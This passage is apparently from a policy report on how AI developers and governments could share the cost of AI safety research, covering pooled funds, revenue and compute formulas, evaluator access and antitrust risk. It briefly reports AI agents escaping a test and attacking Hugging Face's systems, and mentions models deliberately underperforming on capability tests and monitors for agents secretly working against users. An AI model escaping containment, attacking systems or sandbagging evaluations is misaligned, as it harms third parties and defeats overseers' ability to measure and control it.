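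|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,200 | 0.12 |
| $50 million | $143,000 | 0.29 |
| $1 billion | $676,000 | 0.07 |
| $30 billion | $21.2 million | 0.07 |

Medium-sized firms pay the highest percentage, and the largest firms pay a much lower one, as they did at SEMATECH. A firm with $30 billion in revenue still pays about 31 times as much as one with $1 billion.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion, about two-thirds of it from these charges. A safety fund could copy how FINRA manages this money. FINRA publishes its rates years ahead so that firms can plan, and in March 2026 it returned $100 million because it had collected more than it expected. It also leaves fines out of its budget, so it doesn't need to punish members to cover its costs.

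FINRA's record is evidence that competitors can tolerate a size-based formula once the law requires it. It doesn't show that brokers would have joined by choice, since a broker that refused would usually have to close. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will also depend on whether developers can refuse to pay.

### The price of staying out

Each of these groups could make staying out costly.

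| Group | How it set members' payments | What a company lost by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | 1 percent of chip sales, with a floor and a ceiling | Early access to equipment and research |
| Marine Well Containment Company | Equal ownership and a share of the costs | Ready access to equipment, unless it paid per well or used a rival system |
| INPO | Number of reactors | Possibly its insurance |
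| FINRA | Revenue, trading and staff | Usually the right to do business |

Containment equipment can be in only one place at a time, and its owners can charge others to use it. A secure facility for testing AI models would be similar, so developers might well pay for one, as the oil companies paid for their equipment. A fund for published research would have less to withhold from nonmembers. If the benefits of membership, including a vote on spending, were worth less than the dues, the fund would need help from a government or an insurer.

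### A vote that binds the whole industry

In *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards* (1993), the economist Paul Romer proposed letting companies in an industry vote on a levy to pay for research that benefits many firms. If enough of the industry voted in favour, every firm would have to pay, including those that had voted against. Irwin and Klenow note that Romer cited SEMATECH as a prototype, but SEMATECH couldn't charge a firm that hadn't joined.

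The proposal combines a fixed share with a condition, which removes the reward for holding out. In the five-developer example, a pact that needs only four signatures gives the fifth developer a reason to stay out. Under a levy that needs four votes, the fifth developer gets 10 however it votes if the other four vote yes. If its vote decides the result, it gets 10 by voting yes and 0 by voting no, so it never gains by voting no.

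The vote can also overrule a developer that really doesn't want the fund. If one of the five values each unit at only 0.1, a fund of 50 is worth 5 to it, so paying its share of 10 leaves it 5 worse off. It would refuse to sign a pact that needed all five. In a vote that needs four, the others outvote it and gain 10 each. It would still have to pay, but it might lobby to repeal the levy or help as little as possible with the research.

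If the industry counted votes by revenue, a dominant developer could block the levy alone, or perhaps impose it alone. With one vote per company, several small developers could vote for a levy that fell mostly on a large one. Weitzman's proposed climate assembly would have used a similar vote, but there is no world government to make countries accept the result. A legislature can make companies that sell within its borders accept one, but it would first have to pass a law making the vote binding.

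### Legal protection for joint research

American antitrust law normally lets victims of an illegal agreement between competitors recover three times their losses. Fear of such claims could deter rivals from even harmless joint research. Congress reduced the risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which it extended to joint production in 1993. Courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, and can't treat it as illegal in itself. If the venture notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a plaintiff who wins can generally recover only the actual loss.

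SEMATECH filed its notice in April 1988. The oil companies filed theirs in August 2010, four weeks after announcing their plan, and again when BP joined, according to the Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2011). A safety fund could probably file a notice too if it kept to research and testing.

The Act limits damages, but it doesn't make an illegal agreement legal, so developers couldn't count on it to protect a pact to slow down. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four developers, accusing them of making such a pact. Ventures report changes in membership to keep their protection up to date, and the government publishes those changes, so a developer couldn't easily leave a registered fund unnoticed.

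## What AI developers and governments have paid and promised so far

Since October 2023, AI developers, governments and foundations have set up three pooled funds for shared AI safety work. Together, the funds have announced about $56 million, a little over a quarter of what SEMATECH spent in a single year. Their organisers have published no formula for dividing the cost and no condition that makes one contributor's payment depend on another's.

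### Three pooled funds

The oldest of these arrangements is the AI Safety Fund, which began with the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The total is a little over $10 million. The Forum doesn't say how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether the four companies paid equal amounts or the foundations gave most of the money. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024, but the Forum doesn't name either as a contributor to the fund.

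The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, 11 projects received more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. More than 100 teams had applied. The funded projects included monitors to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users, and tests of whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners in December 2025, which is slow for such a fast-changing field.

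Part of the delay may have come from a change of management. The Meridian Institute, the non-profit that ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The takeover kept the fund going but put the developers' own industry body in charge of grants for independent tests of their models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. It has not said whether it will ask members to pay again.

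The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, the largest of the three. It started in 2025 as a £15 million fund, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and an unstated amount from Microsoft (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several foundations, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia also support it. Google DeepMind isn't listed as a funder, although one of its scientists sits on the advisory board.

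OpenAI gave about a fifth of the total. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant had no influence on which projects the fund chose, and only paid for more of the proposals that experts had already approved. About 60 projects share £27 million, so OpenAI's money would cover about 12 of them. This is a good way to take money from a developer, because the developer can see what its payment adds but can't steer the money towards research that suits its products.

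The UK government also promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it hasn't happened. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Nobody has publicly explained the change, and it doesn't necessarily mean that a funder refused to pay. Researchers who had planned around a second round had to look for funding elsewhere.

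The newest fund is for research on what happens when AI agents from many different companies interact. Google DeepMind announced it in June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research (Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026)). Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the fund offers up to $10 million, in grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, and took applications until 9 August. The $10 million is a maximum, so the backers could spend less without breaking their promise.

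| Fund | Size | Developers and tech companies that back it | Published amounts | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Over $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | None for any single payer | Administrator closed, and the Forum took over |
| Alignment Project (2025) | Over £27 million (about $36 million) | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | OpenAI's £5.6 million | Grew from £15 million, but the second round is unlikely in 2026 |
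| Multi-agent safety call (2026) | Up to $10 million | Google DeepMind, Google.org | None for any single payer | None yet |

All three therefore rely on open-ended pledges, and they do fairly well on the first test of participation. Four rival companies paid into the AI Safety Fund without a formula or a law, and three of them later backed a fund run by a foreign government. The multi-agent fund also pays for work on one of the gaps that Delaney and colleagues found in companies' published safety research.

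But there is no evidence yet on whether members of these funds will stay, because the funds have no schedule for repeat payments. Donors to the World Bank's IDA, by contrast, pay again every three years. The AI funds are also small, which makes joining easy, as it does for NATO's common budget.

Governments have promised much more when they could choose the recipient. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. That is about six times the size of the Alignment Project. But this deal was easier to make than a common fund, because the two governments knew who would get the money and, with only two payers, neither could hold back unnoticed. It is weak evidence of whether five or ten governments would pay into a fund whose projects nobody had chosen yet.

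### What 1 percent of revenue would raise

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI reportedly had $10 billion. One percent of their combined revenue for the quarter would be $270 million, nearly five times as much as all three funds have announced since 2023. If revenue stayed at that level, one percent would come to more than $1 billion a year.

A levy of about 0.05 percent of revenue on the same two companies could raise $56 million in a year. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project equals its revenue from about an hour and 40 minutes of the third quarter.

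These figures make the developers look stingier than they are, because they leave out what companies spend on their own safety research, some of which is published, and what they give directly to outside researchers. A company with enormous revenue can also be losing money. But the pooled funds are tiny next to what even a modest formula would collect. If a 1 percent rule got only one of the two companies to pay, it would raise more in a quarter than the three funds combined.

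Researchers could have used more money than the pooled funds supplied. The AI Safety Fund turned down about nine applicants in ten in its second round, and the Alignment Project had approved proposals that were waiting for OpenAI's grant. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, more than the three funds combined. It is much less clear that researchers could use $1 billion a year, unless a large part of it paid for computing power.

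### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

The closest any frontier developer has come to a fixed share is a promise OpenAI made about its own research. In July 2023, it said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this.

Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20 percent. OpenAI may count alignment work by other teams towards the total, and the four years run until July 2027. But OpenAI doesn't appear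 to have published figures that would let anyone check, and the available evidence suggests that it didn't keep the promise while the team existed.

Part of the problem was the wording, which tied the amount to the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI has acquired far more since. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year, promises 20 of them over four years and delivers 5 a year. If its total doubles every year, those 5 units fall from 5 percent of the total in the first year to 0.6 percent in the fourth. The company could keep its promise in full and still use almost all its new capacity for other things.

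OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the 20 percent over the four years, or which projects would count as alignment. It owed nothing to anyone outside the company, so nobody could demand that it deliver. The chips were just as useful for training the next product, so the pledge faced the competition for computing power that Gan describes.

OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its chips is weak evidence against contribution formulas in general, because the company chose the number itself and no rival's contribution depended on it. It does show that a percentage achieves little without a clear base, a timetable and somebody entitled to collect. Cash was easier to deliver. The £5.6 million OpenAI promised to the Alignment Project was a far smaller commitment than the chips, but the UK AI Security Institute now reports that the project has awarded all of its £27 million.

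### A promise that a rival matched the same day

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, most of them running an unreleased model, escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on developers to slow down. In it, Anthropic committed "unilaterally", as a first step, to giving outside evaluators continuing access like what its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them.

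Anthropic went ahead without waiting for others to agree, though Amodei asked governments to require other developers to match it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic.

Giving evaluators access makes a company look trustworthy to customers, staff and regulators, and makes a rival that refuses look worse. One company's decision to give access can therefore encourage others to follow, whereas the simplest economic theory, Olson and Zeckhauser's model, predicts that a member cuts its own effort when another does more. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way companies influence each other in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.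 Amodei has a stake in this account, but it fits the joint-product model, in which members contribute more when contributing brings them private benefits.

It's also hard to know how much of OpenAI's promise was a response to Anthropic. The runaway agents were OpenAI's, so it had its own reasons to reassure the public that week.

The companies took longer to deliver. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work, with company laptops and office space (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic had since become more flexible. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares what the two companies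 delivered.

| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Separate topics agreed in advance, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| Length | Meant to be continuing | Pilots, including four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and staff, and no access to internal chat |
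| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less than METR does. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

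OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

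OpenAI now says the programme fulfils a different commitment, a voluntary accord that leaders of six AI companies, including OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September. The accord asks each company to hire an independent external auditor and to set up a board committee that reviews the auditor's reports (CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026)). thezvi thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly meets that standard. If so, the accord widened participation from two companies to six, but it also gave OpenAI an easier standard to cite than the one it had accepted 17 days earlier. Delegates at the Model United Nations conferences similarly won over reluctant countries by accepting a lower carbon price.

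The matching announcement came quickly, but the access itself was matched poorly, largely because "employee-like access" had no agreed meaning. Anthropic's promise happened to be unconditional. If it had depended on OpenAI doing the same, Anthropic would have had to decide in November whether four narrow pilots counted, and perhaps to send METR's staff home if they didn't. Sending them home would have hurt Anthropic's own safety work and told the public less about its models. A fund could avoid the argument over definitions by matching dollars.

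The episode can't show whether developers would match each other's financial contributions, though, because both companies promised access, not money. Giving access requires staff time and some loss of secrecy but brings a company publicity, while paying into a common fund uses cash and helps competitors as much as the payer. Conditional pledges of money between frontier developers remain untested.

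### The antitrust suit

Six days after the exchange of 12 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They say that Amodei's essay and the public replies from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

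The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to rivals deciding together that competition has become too dangerous (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). A law firm's summary from 8 November describes the complaint but no ruling (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026). The plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that public statements of support were an agreement.

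American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. When a company pledges to act if its rivals do, and they accept, it has publicly made an agreement with them, which it would not have done with an unconditional pledge. The condition that makes the pledge useful in theory therefore also helps establish the agreement, which is part of what a plaintiff would have to prove.

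An agreement is illegal only if it restrains competition, so the subject of the pledge matters more than its form. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, without asking whether they did any good. Joint research gets the more lenient treatment that Congress gave ventures like SEMATECH. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company keeps its own timetable. A developer's offer to pay $50 million into a research fund if another developer does the same is probably defensible, but an offer to delay its next model if the other does too carries much greater legal risk, however good the reason.

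Some designs for a fund would carry more legal risk. If members owed a large share of their computing power, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed to withhold chips they could have used to build better products. A formula based on revenue or computing power would also require figures that competitors aren't supposed to share, so members would do better to send those figures to an independent accountant and publish only the amount each member owes.

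Going through a third party does not fully protect developers. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly coordinated their room rates by feeding private data into the same software. The court found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that each hotel knew its rivals were doing the same. In 2025 a different appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit about Las Vegas, and that court's rulings bind the California court hearing the AI case. Hotel pricing is very different from safety research, but a fund that collected each developer's spending plans would be wise not to share them with the others.

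Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed one but thought official guidance would help. One of them warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors.

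Officials were less worried about ordinary safety work. Justice Department antitrust chief Stanley Woodward suggested existing law already allows for it and was considering new guidance. He offered to meet any developer with a concern, and said in mid-September that none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). Two days earlier, OpenAI's head of global policy had said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, so fear of antitrust law evidently hadn't stopped them from talking.

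Developers that want to make their payments conditional on each other's could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission are also rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which date from 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop subscribers from suing. But a court might give the government's view some weight, and a letter would make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve a conditional payment to a research fund.

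## Proposals for joint funding of AI safety

AI developers have so far chosen for themselves how much to give to shared safety work. People who want them to give far more usually propose a percentage but seldom propose a common fund. Under most of these plans, each developer would spend the percentage on its own research, which helps other developers only if it publishes the results.

### From research budgets to computing power

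In 2023 a group of prominent AI scientists asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues repeated the request in 2024, as Gan notes. Everyone would pay at the same rate, but each would keep its own money and decide what counted as safety. Because it was only a request, a developer could ignore it with little consequence. A third is probably far more than developers spend now. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of 2026, though that figure depends on rough labels.

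At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024, senior scientists from China and Western countries called on states, companies and philanthropists to create Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. The funds would pay for independent safety research and for ways to check developers' claims about their systems. They would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. But the scientists set no formula for dividing the cost, so a developer reluctant to contribute could endorse the proposal and wait for governments to pay.

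In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposed that companies contribute computing power (compute) instead of money. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government require each frontier company to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research and publish the results, or donate that compute to outside safety non-profits. The minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise to about 25 percent. Because the plan mainly aims to slow AI development, at the 25 percent level another 70 percent would go to serving customers and 5 percent to making models more capable.

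The publication rule is meant to discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety work. Auditors would check whether a company had published its code and results, which is much easier than judging whether the work was really about safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The AI Futures Project still assumes that the 25 percent would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent of compute for capability research.

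However, companies that have to publish everything may keep their newest methods out of safety experiments, and research on outdated systems is less useful. The plan would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. Companies could hide capability work under any of these exceptions, which is a good reason to start at 5 percent, a level the group would accept even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities.

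Publishing also does little to improve the quality of the research. If every developer can read the results, a developer gains almost as much from a rival's discovery as from its own, so it might fill its quota with easy experiments that don't need its best staff. Donated compute avoids this problem if the recipients choose their own projects. A common fund would also avoid it if independent experts chose the projects, as they do at the Alignment Project.

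A federal law would require reluctant developers to pay and reassure willing ones that their American rivals were paying too. The AI Futures Project thinks state laws or an agreement between companies might be enough for some of its proposals.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes tying the share to model capability. Companies would promise 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as models improve further. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear plants, which often spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety.

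The argument for 205 is rougher. ptd assumes that AI's danger doubles with every 5 points, and admits that this is heavily simplified. By that rule, a model at 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. The most damaging AI attack so far, a hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably cost between $3 billion and $6 billion. An attack 150 times as bad would cost $450 billion to $900 billion, a range that includes ptd's figure of $700 billion for the Chernobyl disaster.

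A trigger makes a promise easier to sign because the cost comes later. NATO's members likewise found it easier to agree to a spending target that was ten years away. A trigger also gives a developer a reason to make its models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for instance by training a model further on the tested tasks to see what it can really do. ptd considers 25 percent far too little for such capable models, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent.

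*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also favours a threshold. If automated AI research became dangerous enough, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. The paper recommends that any such policy avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers. A voluntary percentage contribution would disadvantage them if they were the only ones to sign up.

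### Who would give up the compute?

A developer that must give more compute to safety can take it from serving customers or from capability research. Gan's model of compute allocation compares these two options over the 18 months between AI automating software engineering and AI outdoing top human experts at nearly everything. The model assumes that if capability research continues at full speed, humans have a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during that time. Gan took this number from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the results show what follows from that group's judgments and aren't forecasts.

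In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. A regulator tries to minimize the risk within two limits: customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise get during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no advance in capability can arrive more than a year late.

| Rule | Capability research (%) | Safety (%) | Customers (%) | Risk of catastrophe (%) |
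|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 | 5 | 45 | 75.0 |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50 | 14.8 | 35.2 | 57.7 |
| Customers pay, most of it early | 50 | Over 33 at first, later 5 | The rest | 51.0 |
| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7 | 14.3 | 45 | 54.8 |

(The last row assumes that customers can never use more than 45 percent of the compute.)

Moving compute from capability research to safety reduces the risk by 25 percent more than moving the same amount from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it also delays the finished system, so customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need. How much they lose by waiting depends on how many of those chips could serve them. If customers would end up with more than 63.5 percent of all compute, taking the safety compute from them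 sacrifices less; otherwise, some should also come from capability research.

This threshold depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. For example, a developer that spends most of its compute on capability research loses less time from each cut to that research. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent of the total, it is the cheaper source of compute, however many chips customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share spent on capability research could be below 64 percent.

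Spending the safety compute early reduces the risk by almost 7 points more than spending a constant share, for the same loss to customers. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less while models are still relatively weak. This counts against plans that start low and rise. ptd's trigger of 205 is close to 210, the level at which AI outdoes top experts in the AI Futures Project's model and at which Gan's 18 months end. A developer that waited for the trigger would have missed the best time to contribute. In Gan's model, shifting safety research later relative to serving customers would make sense only if the research became more than three times as productive over the period.

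A constant share is easier to negotiate, and Gan finds that uncertainty about how well safety research works is a poor reason to avoid one. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, a constant rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 points of the best constant rule chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, the gap reached 5.9 points if freed chips could go straight to customers. Before fixing a percentage, a regulator would therefore learn more from measuring how much safety work advances capabilities than from measuring how productive safety research is.

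Gan models a single developer that obeys the regulator, and represents its rivals only by a one-year limit on delay. The results therefore can't show whether one developer would contribute if another refused. They do suggest that a developer could more easily adopt a share alone if the compute came from serving customers rather than from capability research. It would then lose revenue but still reach every milestone on time. Taking the compute from research would also put it behind its rivals, giving it a stronger reason to insist that they do the same. Lost revenue might slow it down too, by leaving less money for chips, but in the model total compute doesn't depend on revenue.

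### A standards body without a fee rule

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. It would be modelled on FINRA, which charges stockbrokers partly according to their revenue. Hassabis wrote that its funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Large-scale testing requires a lot of compute and expensive staff.

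By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had tentatively named their planned organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes plans to set standards for testing and incident reports and to certify outside auditors, but gives no rule for setting fees. The founders might pay equal amounts, pay according to their size, or charge for each test.

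The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration, and they now plan to go ahead without it. FINRA can collect its fees mainly because a broker that refuses to join usually has to close. Without federal backing, the Authority would lack that power, so a developer that disliked its fees could stay out unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on its approval. Approval could be worth paying for if a developer sells to banks or hospitals, but it would be worth much less to one that gives its models away.

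Smaller developers may also distrust an organisation that their largest competitors set up. The Straits Times reports that the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Charging members by revenue and giving each one vote might reassure small developers, but the large ones would then pay most of the costs and could be outvoted on every decision.

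The White House accord of September 2026 has more members but no shared fund. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and said they would aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. If each company hires its own auditor, none can free ride on another's payment. But an auditor has a reason to please a client that pays its fees and can replace it. The companies could weaken that incentive by paying into a shared fund and having the Standards Authority assign the auditors and pay them from it. Gan points out that the accord also doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

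### A share of future profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which a developer promises a large share of any extremely large future profits to good causes. Signing costs little at first because such profits may never come. The clause also works well when developers' fortunes change quickly, since a developer pays only if it becomes very rich.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask when competing firms would sign such a clause. In their model, firms race to build an AI that transforms society, and a firm can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. If there's no disaster, winning is worth 1. A losing firm's payoff then depends on its enmity towards the winner, which runs from 0 (a rival's victory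 is as good as its own) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose one firm leads another by 0.2, where giving up all precautions gains a firm 1 in speed, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other firm can overtake by setting its own safety just below $s - 0.2$, which is also about what winning would then be worth to it. Losing is worth $0.2s$. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making it worthwhile to overtake, so it chooses

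$$s - 0.2 = 0.2s, \quad \text{which gives } s = 0.25$$

The chance of a disaster is therefore 75 percent. Now suppose the firms sign a windfall clause and think well of the causes it supports, so their enmity towards the donations is only 0.2. The table shows the result.

| Who has signed | Share of winnings promised (%) | Chance of disaster (%) | Value to the leader | Value to the other firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
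| Nobody | – | 75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Leader only | 80 | 37.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Both | 50 | 55 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Both | 80 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

If both firms promise 80 percent, losing to a fully safe leader is worth 0.68 to the other firm, and overtaking it only 0.67. The other firm therefore stops trying to overtake, and the leader can choose full safety without being overtaken. In this example the leader gains even if it signs alone, and the other firm then gains by joining. In the five-developer fund, by contrast, each developer did better by letting the others pay.

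The result depends on where the money goes. If the firms disliked the donations as much as a rival's victory (0.8), an 80 percent clause would reduce the value to the leader from 0.25 to 0.16, and the leader would refuse to sign. A safety fund that wants this kind of promise should therefore support work its members value.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from signing in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. Firms that sign before any firm has a clear lead rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. To stop firms from waiting for one another to sign, they borrow the idea of an assurance contract, under which a firm owes money only if all its competitors have signed and it then earns windfall profits.

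This is close to a fund that binds firms only once their rivals sign, though the money would go to good causes in general. Even if the clause directed the money to safety research, most of it would arrive after the race, too late to make the winning system safer. In the model, the clause reduces risk by making firms less desperate to win, and it doesn't pay for any research. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with enormous profits might also be powerful enough to escape the contract.

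### Promises to a rival, with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a conditional promise about how to behave. Two teams race for a large prize. A safe team takes precautions that slightly reduce its payoff in every round. An unsafe team skips these precautions and moves faster, but may suffer a disaster that destroys its winnings. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has done better.

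If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is above 78 percent, teams learn to be safe without any rules. When it is below 33 percent, the two teams earn more together by taking the risk. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would earn more if both were safe, but recklessness spreads because an unsafe team beats a safe one to the prize.

Han and colleagues study an arrangement in which a team can offer to commit to safety before a race, and the commitment holds only if the other team agrees. If a team breaks its commitment, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down. Teams that refuse to commit can take risks without a penalty. Han and colleagues find that this arrangement leads to good outcomes at every level of risk in a short race. Punishing every unsafe team can do harm when the risk is low, because it stops gambles that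 would have succeeded.

A funding pact could follow the same design, with no payment due until a rival signs and a penalty for any signatory that doesn't pay. A developer that refused would lose the benefit of its rival's payment. But the model includes only the teams' winnings, not the losses of the public, who would suffer most in a real disaster. A gamble that benefits two developers may be terrible for everyone else, so the case for leaving non-signatories alone is weaker than it appears in the model.

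*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. This may discourage competitors from cutting corners, since they would gain less of an advantage if OpenAI did the same. But one company's carelessness could also lead a more careful company to weaken its safeguards.

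### Revenue, compute or research budget?

The next table compares the funding proposals.

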